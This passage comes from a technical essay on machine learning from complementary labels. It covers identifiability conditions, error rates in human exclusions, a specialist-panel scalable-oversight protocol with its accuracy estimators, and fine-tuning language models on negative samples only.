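where *i* is the true class of *x* and *j* is any other class the student might predict. The KL divergence measures how quickly data reveal which of two distributions they come from, and between two sets it means the smallest divergence between a member of one and a member of the other. If γ is positive, the student can learn the correct classifier. If it isn't, there are cases in which learning becomes arbitrarily hard, so the paper describes separation as sufficient and "almost necessary". A student who knows nothing about the supervisor's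 habits has to allow every row for every class. The sets then coincide and separation fails.

An older condition doesn't require the student to know *Q*. Cour and colleagues (2011) and Liu and Dietterich (2014) studied learning from candidate sets, which are lists of labels that include the right one. An exclusion leaves a candidate set of *K* − 1 classes. As Wang, Ning and Roth restate it, the "small ambiguity degree" condition requires that no wrong label always appears alongside the right one. When the supervisor excludes one class at a time, this means *Q*ⱼₖ is above zero for every pair of different classes, so whatever the right answer is, the supervisor sometimes excludes each wrong one. If each example has a definite class, the right class is the only one the supervisor never excludes, and the student can find it by predicting excluded classes as rarely as possible.

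Invertibility and small ambiguity are independent. Suppose a supervisor always says "not B" when the answer is A, "not C" when it is B and "not A" when it is C. This *Q* has an inverse, and a student who knows it can infer the right answer from a single exclusion. But the supervisor never excludes C when the answer is A, so the ambiguity condition fails. A student who doesn't know *Q* can't tell from "not B" whether the answer is A or C.

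The four diagnoses can also illustrate the opposite case, with heart attack paired with acid reflux and pneumonia with bronchitis. The supervisor excludes the other member of the right answer's pair half the time, and each of the remaining two diagnoses a quarter of the time. The ambiguity condition holds because the supervisor excludes each wrong diagnosis some of the time. But a group of patients split evenly between heart attack and reflux gets each of the four exclusions a quarter of the time, and so does a group split evenly between pneumonia and bronchitis. Because the two groups have the same exclusion rates, *Q* has no inverse.

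| Condition | Demand on the exclusions | Must the student know *Q*? | Must each example have one definite class? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible *Q* (Yu and colleagues) | *Q* has an inverse | Yes | No | Sufficient, and necessary if any mix of classes can occur |
| Small ambiguity degree (Cour and colleagues; Liu and Dietterich) | The supervisor sometimes excludes every wrong class, whatever the right one is | No | Yes | Sufficient but not necessary |
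| Separation (Wang, Ning and Roth) | The possible rows of any two classes stay apart | At least in part | Yes | Sufficient and almost necessary |

When two supervisors split the examples between them and neither can separate two classes, pooling their verdicts usually won't help. Pooling can even destroy information. Suppose two doctors each see half the patients with each disease. One excludes heart attack for pneumonia patients and reflux for bronchitis patients, and the other does the reverse. Each doctor's exclusions separate the two lung diseases perfectly. But if the records don't show which doctor gave which verdict, heart attack and reflux are excluded equally often for both diseases, so the pooled verdicts can't separate them.

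### Finding out the supervisor's habits

A student who doesn't know *Q* can't infer it from exclusions alone, because many combinations of habits and class probabilities produce the same frequencies. Yu and colleagues therefore use anchor points, which are examples that certainly belong to a known class. For an anchor point of class *j*, the formula above reduces to *P*(*ȳ* = *k* | *x*) = *Q*ⱼₖ. To estimate *Q*, they train a network to predict which class the supervisor will exclude, then average its predictions over five or ten anchor points per class.

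Someone therefore has to label a few easy examples correctly, 50 or 100 in total for ten classes. The estimate of *Q* can also be poor. On CIFAR-10 with uniform exclusions, the student reached 73% accuracy with the true *Q* but only 43% with the estimated one. When the supervisor used only three exclusions for each true class, accuracy was 85.3% with the true *Q* and 84.6% with the estimated one. *Q* is easier to estimate when the supervisor uses fewer exclusions per class, because each non-zero entry gets more data.

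Another way is to collect several independent verdicts on each example. The mathematics comes from a theorem of Kruskal. Give each of three labellers a matrix like *Q*, and define its Kruskal rank as the largest number *n* for which every set of *n* rows is linearly independent. If the labellers' verdicts are independent once the true class is fixed, and

$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ge 2K+2,$$

where the *I*s are the three Kruskal ranks, then the pattern of joint verdicts determines all three matrices and the share of each class. Three labellers with invertible matrices always satisfy this. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that two labels per example are too few in the two-class case with noisy ordinary labels. There are three unknowns, namely the share of one class and an error rate for each class, while two labels from equally reliable labellers yield only two independent frequencies. A third label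 supplies the missing one. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) applies the theorem to examples that carry several labels at once, using two of the other labels as the extra witnesses.

*Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) extends this approach to labellers who only narrow down the options, as an excluder does. The labellers must be divisible into three groups, two with matrices of full rank and a third with a matrix of rank at least 2, which for rows of probabilities means that no two rows are the same. This condition is sufficient, apart from exceptional coincidences.

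This route needs no ordinary labels, but it needs at least three independent verdicts per example. Doctors who learned from the same textbook may well make the same mistakes on the same patients. The student also learns only that there are four kinds of patient and how the supervisors treat each kind, not which kind has pneumonia. If the supervisors never exclude the right class and sometimes exclude each wrong one, the student can name the classes, because each row of exclusion probabilities then has exactly one zero, at the right class. If there are wrong classes that the supervisors never exclude either, several ways of naming the classes may fit.

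Partial knowledge of the supervisors is sometimes enough to determine the right answer. Wang, Ning and Roth give an example with two classes and two annotators, each with a constant but unknown error rate. The student can't learn the right class from either annotator alone, because an annotator who is usually right and one who is usually wrong produce the same data with the classes swapped. But if the student knows that the first annotator is more reliable by some margin, it can identify the right class as the one the first annotator names more often than the second does.

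*Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (Wang, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) avoids estimating *Q* by assuming more about how the exclusions arise. It assumes that the supervisor excludes each class *k* for a constant fraction *c*ₖ of the examples that don't belong to it, whatever their true class. A supervisor may therefore exclude "truck" more readily than "deer", but it must exclude "truck" equally often for cats, ships and cars. The student then needs only each class's share of the data, which it can estimate under a further assumption. The method can fail badly when exclusion rates do depend on the true class. In tests by Mai and colleagues, concentrated exclusions reduced its accuracy on a 20-class dataset from 18% to 5%, which is no better than guessing.

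Ordinary labels are also often used to choose training settings such as the learning rate, because most experimenters compare settings by checking accuracy on a small set of correctly labeled examples. Wang and colleagues, who collected the human exclusions in *CLImage*, also tried choosing settings using exclusions alone, and accuracy was up to about five points lower. Published results therefore probably overstate somewhat the accuracy possible with a supervisor who can't answer at all.

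### What uniform exclusions ask of a supervisor

One way to collect exclusions is to ask the supervisor about a random class and keep the "no" answers. These exclusions are uniform only if the supervisor says "no" to every wrong class and "yes" to the right one, so it must be a full verifier, able to recognise the right answer when shown it.

A supervisor can often reject the right answer even when few of its exclusions are wrong. Suppose there are ten classes, and a supervisor asked about each class in turn rejects every wrong one but also rejects the right one 30% of the time. Only one question in ten is about the right class, so 0.03/0.93, or about 3%, of the exclusions are wrong.

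The supervisor might instead be allowed to answer "don't know". It then doesn't have to recognise the right answer, but its exclusions are uniform only if it can reject every wrong class equally often. Near misses are usually harder to reject than absurd answers. A supervisor that can't tell pneumonia from bronchitis gives the two diseases identical rows in *Q*, so, as with the cardiologist, the student can't separate them either.

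If the supervisor occasionally rejects the near miss, the student can learn the difference, but slowly. Suppose 2% of the exclusions for each lung disease rule out the other one, compared with one in three under uniform exclusions. The student then needs roughly 17 times as much data to see the same number of exclusions that distinguish the two diseases.

Wang and colleagues tested how people choose wrong answers by showing each image to three crowdworkers and asking each worker to pick any one wrong class from four drawn at random. The workers' choices were far from uniform. On CIFAR-10, they favoured "airplane" and "automobile" overall, but for pictures of vehicles they leaned towards animals. People seem to prefer exclusions that are obviously right, which give the least information about classes easily confused with the correct one.

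The workers also sometimes excluded the true class, in 3.9% of exclusions on CIFAR-10 and between 2.8% and 5.2% on the other three image sets. With ten classes, random exclusions would be wrong only 10% of the time, so the workers made 61% fewer errors than chance on CIFAR-10. Crowdworkers asked to name the right class for the same images made 80% fewer errors than chance. People therefore made fewer errors when excluding a class than when naming the right one, but they did worse relative to chance.

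On CIFAR-10, ordinary labels gave 83% accuracy, more than twice what the best method achieved with human exclusions. Wang and colleagues changed one property of the labels at a time and found that human exclusions do worse than simulated ones mainly because of errors. Removing the wrong exclusions brought accuracy close to the level reached with uniform exclusions. Replacing the human choices with random draws from the same *Q* made little difference, so assuming that the exclusions depend only on the true class does little harm. Bias hardly reduced accuracy, although it made the students overfit more.

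Their results with 20 classes suggest that it also matters whether training accounts for the supervisor's pattern of exclusions. The student scored 8% when the method assumed uniform exclusions and 20% when it used the measured *Q*, which includes the error rates. The second score is close to the 22% the method reached with error-free uniform exclusions. But measuring *Q* required the true labels of the training images.

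A student can still learn the right answer when the supervisor sometimes excludes it by mistake. Wang, Ning and Roth's ambiguity condition for imperfect supervisors requires only that the supervisor exclude the right class less often than each wrong one. An error rate of 3.9% leaves an average of 10.7% for each of the nine wrong classes, so the condition can easily hold, but it fails if people exclude some near miss even less often than the right answer. Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026), in *CAVA*, simulated errors on CIFAR-10 with otherwise uniform exclusions. Accuracy was 69% with 2% errors, 39% with 5%, and 8% with 10%, where the supervisor excludes all ten classes equally often and the labels carry no information. In a similar test with 25% errors, accuracy was about 1%, far below chance, because the student had learned to avoid the right class. The condition correctly predicts the error rate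 at which learning becomes impossible, but a real student that has one exclusion per image and the capacity to memorise it loses much of its accuracy at far lower error rates.

*CAVA* finds wrong exclusions by comparing each image with 2,000 correctly labeled ones. It flags an exclusion if the image looks most like the excluded class. Removing the flagged exclusions from the human CIFAR-10 data raised accuracy from 42% to 80%. A wrong exclusion names the true class, so it can also serve as an ordinary label, and using the flagged exclusions this way raised accuracy to 86%. The data with 20 classes had nearly 49,000 valid exclusions and about a thousand recognised errors. Removing the errors gave only 10% accuracy, while reusing them as ordinary labels gave 49%, so the student learned more from the errors than from the valid exclusions.

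These gains rely heavily on correct answers from elsewhere. The 2,000 labeled images alone were enough to train a student to 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network that measured similarity had also been trained on the correct labels of the images it was screening. Networks trained without those labels also detected the errors well, but Mai, Lin and Nguyen acknowledge that an ordinary classifier trained on the 2,000 images detects them just as well.

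### A hundred classes

The 6% accuracy from uniform exclusions on CIFAR-100 is unsurprising because a random exclusion among 100 equally likely classes supplies only log₂(100/99), or about 0.0145, bits. Exclusions can supply much more if the supervisor favors different wrong classes for each true class. Yu and colleagues had a program choose five wrong classes for each true class and draw all its exclusions from those five. A student trained on these exclusions reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 70% for ordinary labels. However, the program needed the correct label for every image, and its choice of exclusions partly revealed that label.

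Mai and colleagues wanted the same concentration without a supervisor who knows the answer. A network that has learned visual similarity without labels sorts the images into 100 clusters, and a program draws four candidate classes at random for each cluster. The annotator then picks one of the four that doesn't fit the image. The only annotator in their experiments was LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The student estimates *Q* from five correct labels per class and trains by the method of Yu and colleagues. Its accuracy was 46.7% on CIFAR-100, and on a set with 200 classes it rose from 4% to 32%.

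To explain the gain, Mai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate:

$$P(\text{error})\ge\frac{H(Y\mid\bar Y)-I(Y;X)-1}{\log_2(K-1)}.$$

*H*(*Y* | *Ȳ*) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the true class after an exclusion, and *I*(*Y*; *X*) is the number of bits the image supplies about the class. On CIFAR-100, concentrating the exclusions reduced *H*(*Y* | *Ȳ*) from 6.46 to 4.57 bits, which lowers the bound. But if each image clearly shows one of 100 equally common classes, the image supplies log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The bound is then −0.18 for uniform exclusions and −0.46 for concentrated ones, which rules nothing out because error rates can't be negative. The bound is negative whenever the image leaves less than one bit of uncertainty about its class. Even when the bound is positive, lowering it permits a lower error rate but doesn't guarantee one.

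The entropy is more informative than the bound. Mai and colleagues found that a concentrated exclusion gave about two bits of information about the true class, more than a hundred times the 0.0145 bits from a random one. Across their data sets, accuracy generally rose with the information per exclusion. But concentrating the exclusions does not always make them more informative. In a counterexample they give, each class keeps only four possible exclusions, but these are nearly the same four for every class, and the uncertainty about the true class rises from 1.2 to 3.1 bits.

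Little of this information comes from the annotator's judgment. In a test with 20 classes, where a program assigned the four candidates by true class, the student reached 70% accuracy when trained on random choices among them and 69% when trained on LLaVA's choices. In the realistic version, too, a random class from the cluster's list would be the right answer for only about one image in a hundred on average. LLaVA reduced this to about 3 in 10,000, but most of the two bits is information about which cluster the image belongs to. The network that formed the clusters provides that information, and the 500 correct labels connect it to the names of the classes.

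Mai and colleagues also trained a student directly on those correct labels together with uniform exclusions, and it reached 44.5% on CIFAR-100. They compare this with their 46.7% from concentrated exclusions, but that student used a larger network. On the same smaller network, concentrated exclusions score 44.8%, so concentration adds almost nothing on CIFAR-100 when both students can use the same correct labels. It still helps with 200 classes, where the smaller network scores 31% with concentrated exclusions and 27% with uniform ones. The 46.7% also depends on the setup. It fell to 37% with 150 clusters instead of 100, to between 36% and 39% with other annotator models, and by about 8 points with a differently worded question.

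Mai and colleagues also had LLaVA name the class of each image and trained a student on those names. On CIFAR-100, that student scored 36.5%, ten points below the one trained on LLaVA's exclusions. This comes close to surpassing the supervisor in sense (a), since a student did better with LLaVA's rejections than with its answers. But only the student trained on exclusions also had the clusters and the 500 correct labels. And on CIFAR-10, where LLaVA had only ten names to choose from, the student trained on names did better, by 85% to 81%.

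## Specialists who can each rule out one option

The cardiologist can rule out only one diagnosis, but a panel with one specialist for each diagnosis can rule out every wrong answer. Yin and colleagues base a method of scalable oversight on such panels. They use the exclusions to measure an AI system's accuracy without an answer key, and then to search for a more accurate system.

### One question to one specialist

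The protocol needs multiple-choice questions with *K* options and *K* specialists, each responsible for one option. For each question, a program picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the answer lies in their field. With four options, about a quarter of the questions get a "yes", which gives an ordinary label, and the rest get a "no", which rules out one option.

Random questioning gives uniform exclusions only if the answers are always right. A single supervisor would therefore have to verify every option perfectly, but a specialist only has to do so for one option and doesn't need to know anything about the other fields.

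### From exclusions to an accuracy score

Let *A* be the system's accuracy, and let *q* be how often it avoids the excluded option. By the formula of Ishida and colleagues, the error rate is *K* − 1 times the rate at which the system picks the excluded option. So 1 − *A* = (*K* − 1)(1 − *q*), and solving for *A* gives

$$A=(K-1)\,q-(K-2).$$

With four options and *q* = 0.9, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

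The raw score *q* can be misleadingly high. With four options, a system that is always wrong still avoids the excluded option two times in three. Accuracies from 0 to 1 therefore correspond to *q* values from 2/3 to 1, so an error of one point in *q* becomes an error of three points in *A*. With 16 options, it becomes 15 points.

To find the cost in labels, compare the variances of the two estimates. With *n*꜀ exclusions on different questions, the variance is (*A* + *K* − 2)(1 − *A*)/*n*꜀. With *n*ₒ ordinary labels, it is *A*(1 − *A*)/*n*ₒ. The two are equal when

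$$\frac{n_c}{n_o}=1+\frac{K-2}{A}.$$

For *K* = 4 and *A* = 0.7, this is 1 + 2/0.7, so about 3.9 exclusions match one ordinary label. The cost is higher for weaker systems and longer lists of options:

| Accuracy of the system | 4 options | 10 options | 16 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 | 9.9 | 16.6 |
| 70% | 3.9 | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| 30% | 7.7 | 27.7 | 47.7 |

Exclusions are therefore least efficient on hard tasks, where people are also least likely to have ordinary labels.

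Yin and colleagues also prove bounds for finite samples. With 1,000 exclusions, four options and *q* = 0.9, the estimate is within about 11.5 points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. This bound is cautious, since the estimate's standard deviation is only 2.8 points.

### Using the "yes" answers too

The protocol produces both kinds of label, on separate questions, and each kind gives its own unbiased estimate of accuracy. One way to combine them is inverse-variance weighting, which gives more weight to the more precise estimate. The weight on the ordinary labels is

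$$w=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_{\text{comp}})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_{\text{ord}})+\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_{\text{comp}})}.$$

Suppose the specialists answer 100 four-option questions, 25 with "yes" and 75 with "no", and the system's true accuracy is 70%. An estimate of that accuracy has a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points if it uses only the "yes" answers and 10.4 if it uses only the "no" answers. Combining the two estimates, with 56% of the weight on the one from the "yes" answers, lowers the standard deviation to 6.9 points.

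The variances depend on the unknown accuracy, so in practice the weights must be estimated. If they are estimated from the same data, the combined figure is no longer exactly unbiased, but it still approaches the true accuracy as the data grow. The other method is maximum likelihood, which picks the accuracy that makes both observed counts most probable. It requires solving a quadratic equation and gives almost the same results.

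### How well the estimates worked

Yin and colleagues tested the estimators on four question sets: MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects; MedQA, from the US medical licensing exam; GPQA, with graduate-level science questions; and a multiple-choice version of the mathematics benchmark MATH. GPT-5-nano answered the first three and GPT-4.1-nano the fourth. The samples contained 300 labels of each kind, or 120 for GPQA. The combined estimate added *K* − 1 exclusions for every ordinary label. The figures are averages over three runs, followed by the typical standard deviation within a run:

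| Question set | Options | Accuracy on the full set | Ordinary labels | As many exclusions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |
| MATH | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 |
| MATH, reasoning step by step | 5 | 83.9% | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 80.4 ± 5.0 | 83.9 ± 1.6 |

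The combined estimate was off by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 for ordinary labels and 1.8 for exclusions. The average error for exclusions is small partly by luck, since single runs can vary widely.

These tests used a program in place of specialists. It had the right answers and drew each exclusion at random from the wrong options, so the uniform assumption was true by construction and the formula had to be right on average. The results confirm the predicted variances, but they can't show whether real specialists would rule out options this way.

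Two further data sets more closely resemble a division by fields, although a program again produced the verdicts from known answers. EDINET-Bench contains Japanese financial reports, and the system must name each company's industry from a list of 16. If one random specialist judges each of the 496 reports, the expected result is 31 "yes" verdicts, which serve as ordinary labels, and 465 "no" verdicts, which are exclusions. The exclusions gave an estimated accuracy of 10.8% with a standard deviation of 16.5 points, so they couldn't distinguish the system from random guessing, which would score about 6%. The ordinary labels gave 19.4%, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. At that accuracy, about 73 exclusions are needed to match the precision of one ordinary label, so all 465 were equivalent to about six ordinary labels. An extended set of 3,269 reports reduced the standard deviation of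 the exclusion estimate to 5.9 points.

The second set, Medical Abstracts, contains summaries of medical papers sorted by type of disease. It has far more examples and only five categories. The two estimates were 68.8% from exclusions and 70.4% from ordinary labels, each with a standard deviation of about one point.

Concentrating the exclusions on fewer options helped a lot in the training experiments of Mai and colleagues, but it may not be a remedy here when there are 16 or more classes. The formula for *A* assumes uniform exclusions, so it overstates the system's accuracy if specialists mostly exclude options that the system would never choose.

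### Searching for a better workflow

Yin and colleagues then used the exclusions to improve a workflow, a program that sends a language model a series of prompts and combines its replies, without changing any model's weights. In two existing search methods, ADAS and AFlow, a language model writes candidate workflows, and their scores on a validation set guide further attempts. Calculating these scores normally requires correct answers. Yin and colleagues replaced them with scores based on exclusions, using either *q* itself or the estimate of *A* calculated from it.

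The validation sets had 88 questions for GPQA and 120 each for MATH and Medical Abstracts. Accuracy on separate test questions, scored with the correct answers, was as follows:

| Search method and score | GPQA | MATH | Medical Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS, using *q* | 47.2% | 88.1% | 61.6% |
| ADAS, using the estimate of *A* | 42.4% | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| AFlow, using *q* | 47.2% | 86.5% | 68.5% |
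| AFlow, using the estimate of *A* | 47.2% | 86.8% | 68.9% |

In the main comparison, both methods beat all the hand-designed workflows, which included step-by-step reasoning, voting among several answers and debate between models. On Medical Abstracts, the best ADAS workflow lists the medical principles in the text, then classifies the text using that list. The best AFlow workflow writes a review of the text, generates several answers and picks the most consistent one.

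However, the main comparison used only the better of the two scores for each method and task. Averaging the two lowers ADAS from 47.2% to 44.8% on GPQA, from 88.1% to about 86% on MATH and from 67.8% to 64.7% on Medical Abstracts, but hardly changes AFlow's scores.

Yin and colleagues attribute the gaps between the two scores to variance, which is (*K* − 1)² times larger for the estimate of *A* than for *q*. Variance can't fully explain the gaps, because the formula also multiplies the real difference between two workflows by *K* − 1, so the signal grows as much as the noise. The estimate also rises whenever *q* rises, so both scores rank any set of workflows in the same order. The choice of score can matter if the search uses the size of the scores as well as their order, for example by showing them to the model that writes the next workflow. Otherwise, the gaps of up to six points reflect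 chance differences between searches.

Accuracy estimates based on one exclusion per question are noisy. The variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points for a single workflow on GPQA, 10 on Medical Abstracts and 6 on MATH. On GPQA, a workflow with 47% accuracy should choose the excluded option on about 15.5 of the 88 validation questions, and one with 52% accuracy on about 14, so the search would have to detect a five-point improvement from one or two fewer of these errors. Scoring all workflows on the same questions removes some of the noise, but probably not enough to measure such differences reliably.

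The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the exclusions from the effect of the search. The hand-designed workflows weren't found through a comparable search, and a language model may write good workflows even without useful scores. A search guided by random scores would have shown how much the exclusions contributed, and one guided by correct answers would have shown how much was lost by using exclusions instead.

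### Surpassing a member, and surpassing the panel

To see whether a system beats a specialist in sense (a), consider how well a specialist would do alone. Suppose a specialist recognises every case in their own field and guesses among the other options for the rest. If all options are equally common, the specialist is right on

$$\frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac1{K-1}=\frac2K$$

of the questions, which is 50% with four options and 40% with five. The best workflow on GPQA, at 47.2%, falls slightly short of this. The workflows on MATH and Medical Abstracts are well above it, but so were the systems in the estimator tests, with 84% and about 70%, before any search. The comparison is also artificial for GPQA and MATH, where the options aren't fields of knowledge. The program shuffles the options and excludes a position in the list, and no human expert specialises in whether the answer is C.

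Surpassing the whole panel is much harder than surpassing any one specialist. If every specialist judges the same question, one says "yes" and the others say "no", which identifies the right answer. The panel is therefore a full verifier under the protocol's assumptions, and a student can surpass every member without surpassing the panel. The student's only possible advantage over the panel would be that it could answer without consulting the specialists.

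The protocol avoids questioning the whole panel, but this doesn't always save work. With four options, asking specialists one after another until the answer is clear takes 2.25 questions on average. For a system with 70% accuracy, the protocol needs the same number of questions to match the precision of one ordinary label, counting the information from both "yes" and "no" answers. For the financial reports, with 16 industries and an accuracy of about 20%, it needs about 13 questions, more than the average of 8.4 needed to settle a case by asking specialists in turn.

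The program can measure accuracy with even less work by asking a specialist directly about the system's answer. If the system answers "pneumonia", the program asks the lung specialist whether that is right. This one question grades the answer exactly, so the accuracy estimate needs no correction and has no extra variance. Random exclusions are mainly useful when specialists give their verdicts before the system answers, or when the same verdicts must serve many systems. The second case includes workflow search, where direct grading would require new verdicts whenever a workflow gave a new answer.

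If the specialists made mistakes, a student could surpass the panel by pooling verdicts on many similar cases, which could average out errors that mislead the panel on a single case. The simulated specialists never err, so the experiments don't test this. Scoring such a student against the panel's exclusions would also understate its accuracy. Suppose that each of four specialists fails to recognise a tenth of the cases in their own field, but never claims a case from another field. If the student's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, a student with 70% accuracy scores about 64%, and one with 95% accuracy scores about 86%. The better student loses more because a wrong exclusion lowers the score only when the student's answer is right.

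The "yes" answers could help find such mistakes. Mai and colleagues' method for detecting wrong exclusions needs a small set of correct labels for comparison, and a panel produces these as a by-product.

### Tasks that don't divide into fields

Yin and colleagues acknowledge several of these difficulties. Specialists may be biased or unsure, and their fields may overlap. The task must also have a fixed list of options. They suggest that some open-ended tasks can be given one. For example, when a team is looking for the cause of a software fault, the engineers responsible for each component can rule out their own. Without such a list, an exclusion may have no clear meaning. And where people can no longer give feedback and the truth is unclear, accuracy would need a new definition.

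In the software example, a fault may also arise from the interaction of two components that each work correctly, in which case every engineer can honestly say "not mine". The protocol is meant for tasks that are too interdisciplinary for any single expert, but it assumes that every answer belongs to exactly one field and that the expert in that field would recognise it. It can therefore help when no one expert can judge every option, but only if one of them would recognise the correct answer.

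A theoretical paper from 2026 allows broader questions. In *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries*, a program asks whether the true class is in a random set of *m* classes. If ℓ̄ is the average loss over the classes in the set, the risk is

$$R(f)=m\,\mathbb E[\bar\ell\mid\text{yes}]-(m-1)\,\mathbb E[\bar\ell\mid\text{no}].$$

With 16 equally likely classes, a question about eight of them yields one bit of information, while a question about a single class yields only 0.34 bits. But the sets have to be random, whereas a real specialist covers a fixed group of related options. For *m* = 1, the case of Yin and colleagues, the second term vanishes, so this formula would make no use of exclusions. The experiments again simulate the answers from known labels, and the paper leaves noisy and non-uniform questions for later work.

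In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model critiques a stronger model's work instead of ruling out options from a list. The weak model doesn't have to solve the task or give a final verdict on the whole answer. This suits open-ended tasks better, but the critique must not be misleading, and it only helps the stronger model use what it already knows.

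## Fine-tuning language models on rejections alone

A language model can write any text as its answer, so its supervisor has no fixed list of options to rule out but can still reject what the model writes. After a rejection, the model's next answer depends on the probabilities it already gives to other answers and on how training changes them.

### Where the probability goes

Suppose a student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and three wrong answers 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The supervisor rejects the answer at 0.4. In the simplest update, the student drops that answer and scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. The correct answer's probability rises to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, making it the most likely answer.

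Now suppose the two wrong answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.39, and the correct one has 0.01. Rejecting the answer at 0.6 raises the correct answer's probability only to 0.01/0.4 = 0.025, while the other wrong answer rises to 0.975. This rejection is as accurate as the first, but it mainly makes the student more confident in a different wrong answer.

Scaling multiplies all the remaining probabilities by the same factor, so it never changes their order. A correct answer can overtake a more likely wrong one only if the supervisor rejects that wrong answer too. In the second example, one more rejection is enough. A student that guessed at random would need 100 attempts on average to find the correct answer, while a student that drops each rejected answer needs at most three. Dropping answers helps much less when the errors are spread out. If one of a thousand equally likely answers is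 correct, it only halves the average number of attempts, from 1,000 to about 500. Larger gains have to come from generalisation, where rejecting a faulty step in one solution makes the same step less likely in others.

### The gradient of a rejection

Real training changes a model in small steps instead of deleting answers. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, studied the case where those steps use only wrong answers. The student answers a question several times and a program marks each answer right or wrong. Training then ignores the right answers and makes the wrong ones less likely. They call this negative sample reinforcement, and its loss is the total probability of wrong answers:

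$$\mathcal L_{\text{NSR}}=\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\pi(y\mid x)\Big].$$

At each position in its answer, a language model gives every possible word fragment, or token, a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Let π_v be the probability of token *v*, and let *y* be the token that appears in the rejected answer. One training step then changes the score of each token in proportion to

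$$\begin{cases}-\pi_y(1-\pi_y)&\text{if }v=y,\\ \pi_v\,\pi_y&\text{if }v\neq y.\end{cases}$$

This applies to the first example if we treat each whole answer as a single token. Rejecting the answer with probability 0.4 lowers its score by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The correct answer's score rises by 0.12, and the scores of the other two wrong answers rise by 0.08 and 0.04.

The answers that were already more likely get the larger increases. For a small step, the probabilities of the three remaining answers grow at relative rates of 16 to 12 to 8, whereas simple scaling would raise all three by the same factor. This helps in the first example because the correct answer is the most likely of the three. In the second example, the probability of the remaining wrong answer grows almost five times as fast as that of the correct one, so the student favors the wrong answer even more.

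A wrong solution usually contains many correct steps, and training penalises every token in it. The factor 1 − π_y reduces the penalty on tokens the model considers very likely. The update for a token with a probability of 0.99, such as the second half of a common word, is only about a twenty-fifth as large as for a token with a probability of 0.5. Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that the method can correct mistakes without erasing basic knowledge of language.

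### Why rejecting differs from accepting

Zhu and colleagues compare this method with its opposite, positive sample reinforcement, which makes right answers more likely and does not train on wrong ones. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also separates training on right answers from training on wrong ones.

If the supervisor is a full verifier, the two methods have the same goal. Every answer is either right or wrong, so reducing the total probability of wrong answers is the same as increasing the total probability of right ones. Their gradients are also the same on average. In the first example, rejecting the three wrong answers changes the correct answer's score by an average of +0.21 and the others by −0.12, −0.06 and −0.03, and accepting the correct answer produces the same average changes.

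In practice the student draws only a few answers per question, so training on acceptances and training on rejections have different effects. If the student always solves a problem, but in several ways, accepting a solution makes it more likely and the alternatives less likely, so random draws gradually reduce the variety. Training on rejections doesn't change how the student answers such a problem, because there is nothing to reject. If the student never solves a problem, there is nothing to accept, while rejections keep lowering the probability of whatever it wrote last.

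### Training on failures only

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark. In each round, the student wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems. Besides the two one-sided methods, they tested PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that use both right and wrong answers. They then drew 256 answers to each test problem, from MATH itself and from two competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23:

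| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 | AMC pass@1 | AMC pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |

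Training on rejections alone raised the student's first-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, only about a point less than the full algorithms did. It also preserved the base model's pass@256, which training on right answers alone lowered on all three tests. Consistent with this, entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options, stayed close to the base model's when the student trained on wrong answers but fell quickly when it trained on right ones.

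The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. PPO and GRPO included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but Zhu and colleagues left it out of the one-sided methods because those methods worked better without it. They also had to switch off the standard step of subtracting the average reward, because if every answer used in training has a reward of −1, the result is zero and the student learns nothing.

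The base model also started out solving 63% of the MATH test problems at the first attempt, so its situation on most problems was closer to the first example than the second. The results don't show how well rejections work for a model that is almost always wrong.

In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode turned off. The model scored 94.0% on MATH at the first attempt after training on rejections alone, and 93.9% after GRPO. The untrained model already scored 94.5% with that mode on. Training on right answers alone didn't improve the model, and made it considerably worse on MATH and AMC23 when it had more attempts at each problem.

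Zhu and colleagues list several limitations in an appendix. They experimented mainly with Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning, and models with less prior knowledge may respond differently. Their training signal was only whether the final answer was right or wrong. When they trained on rejections alone, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps.

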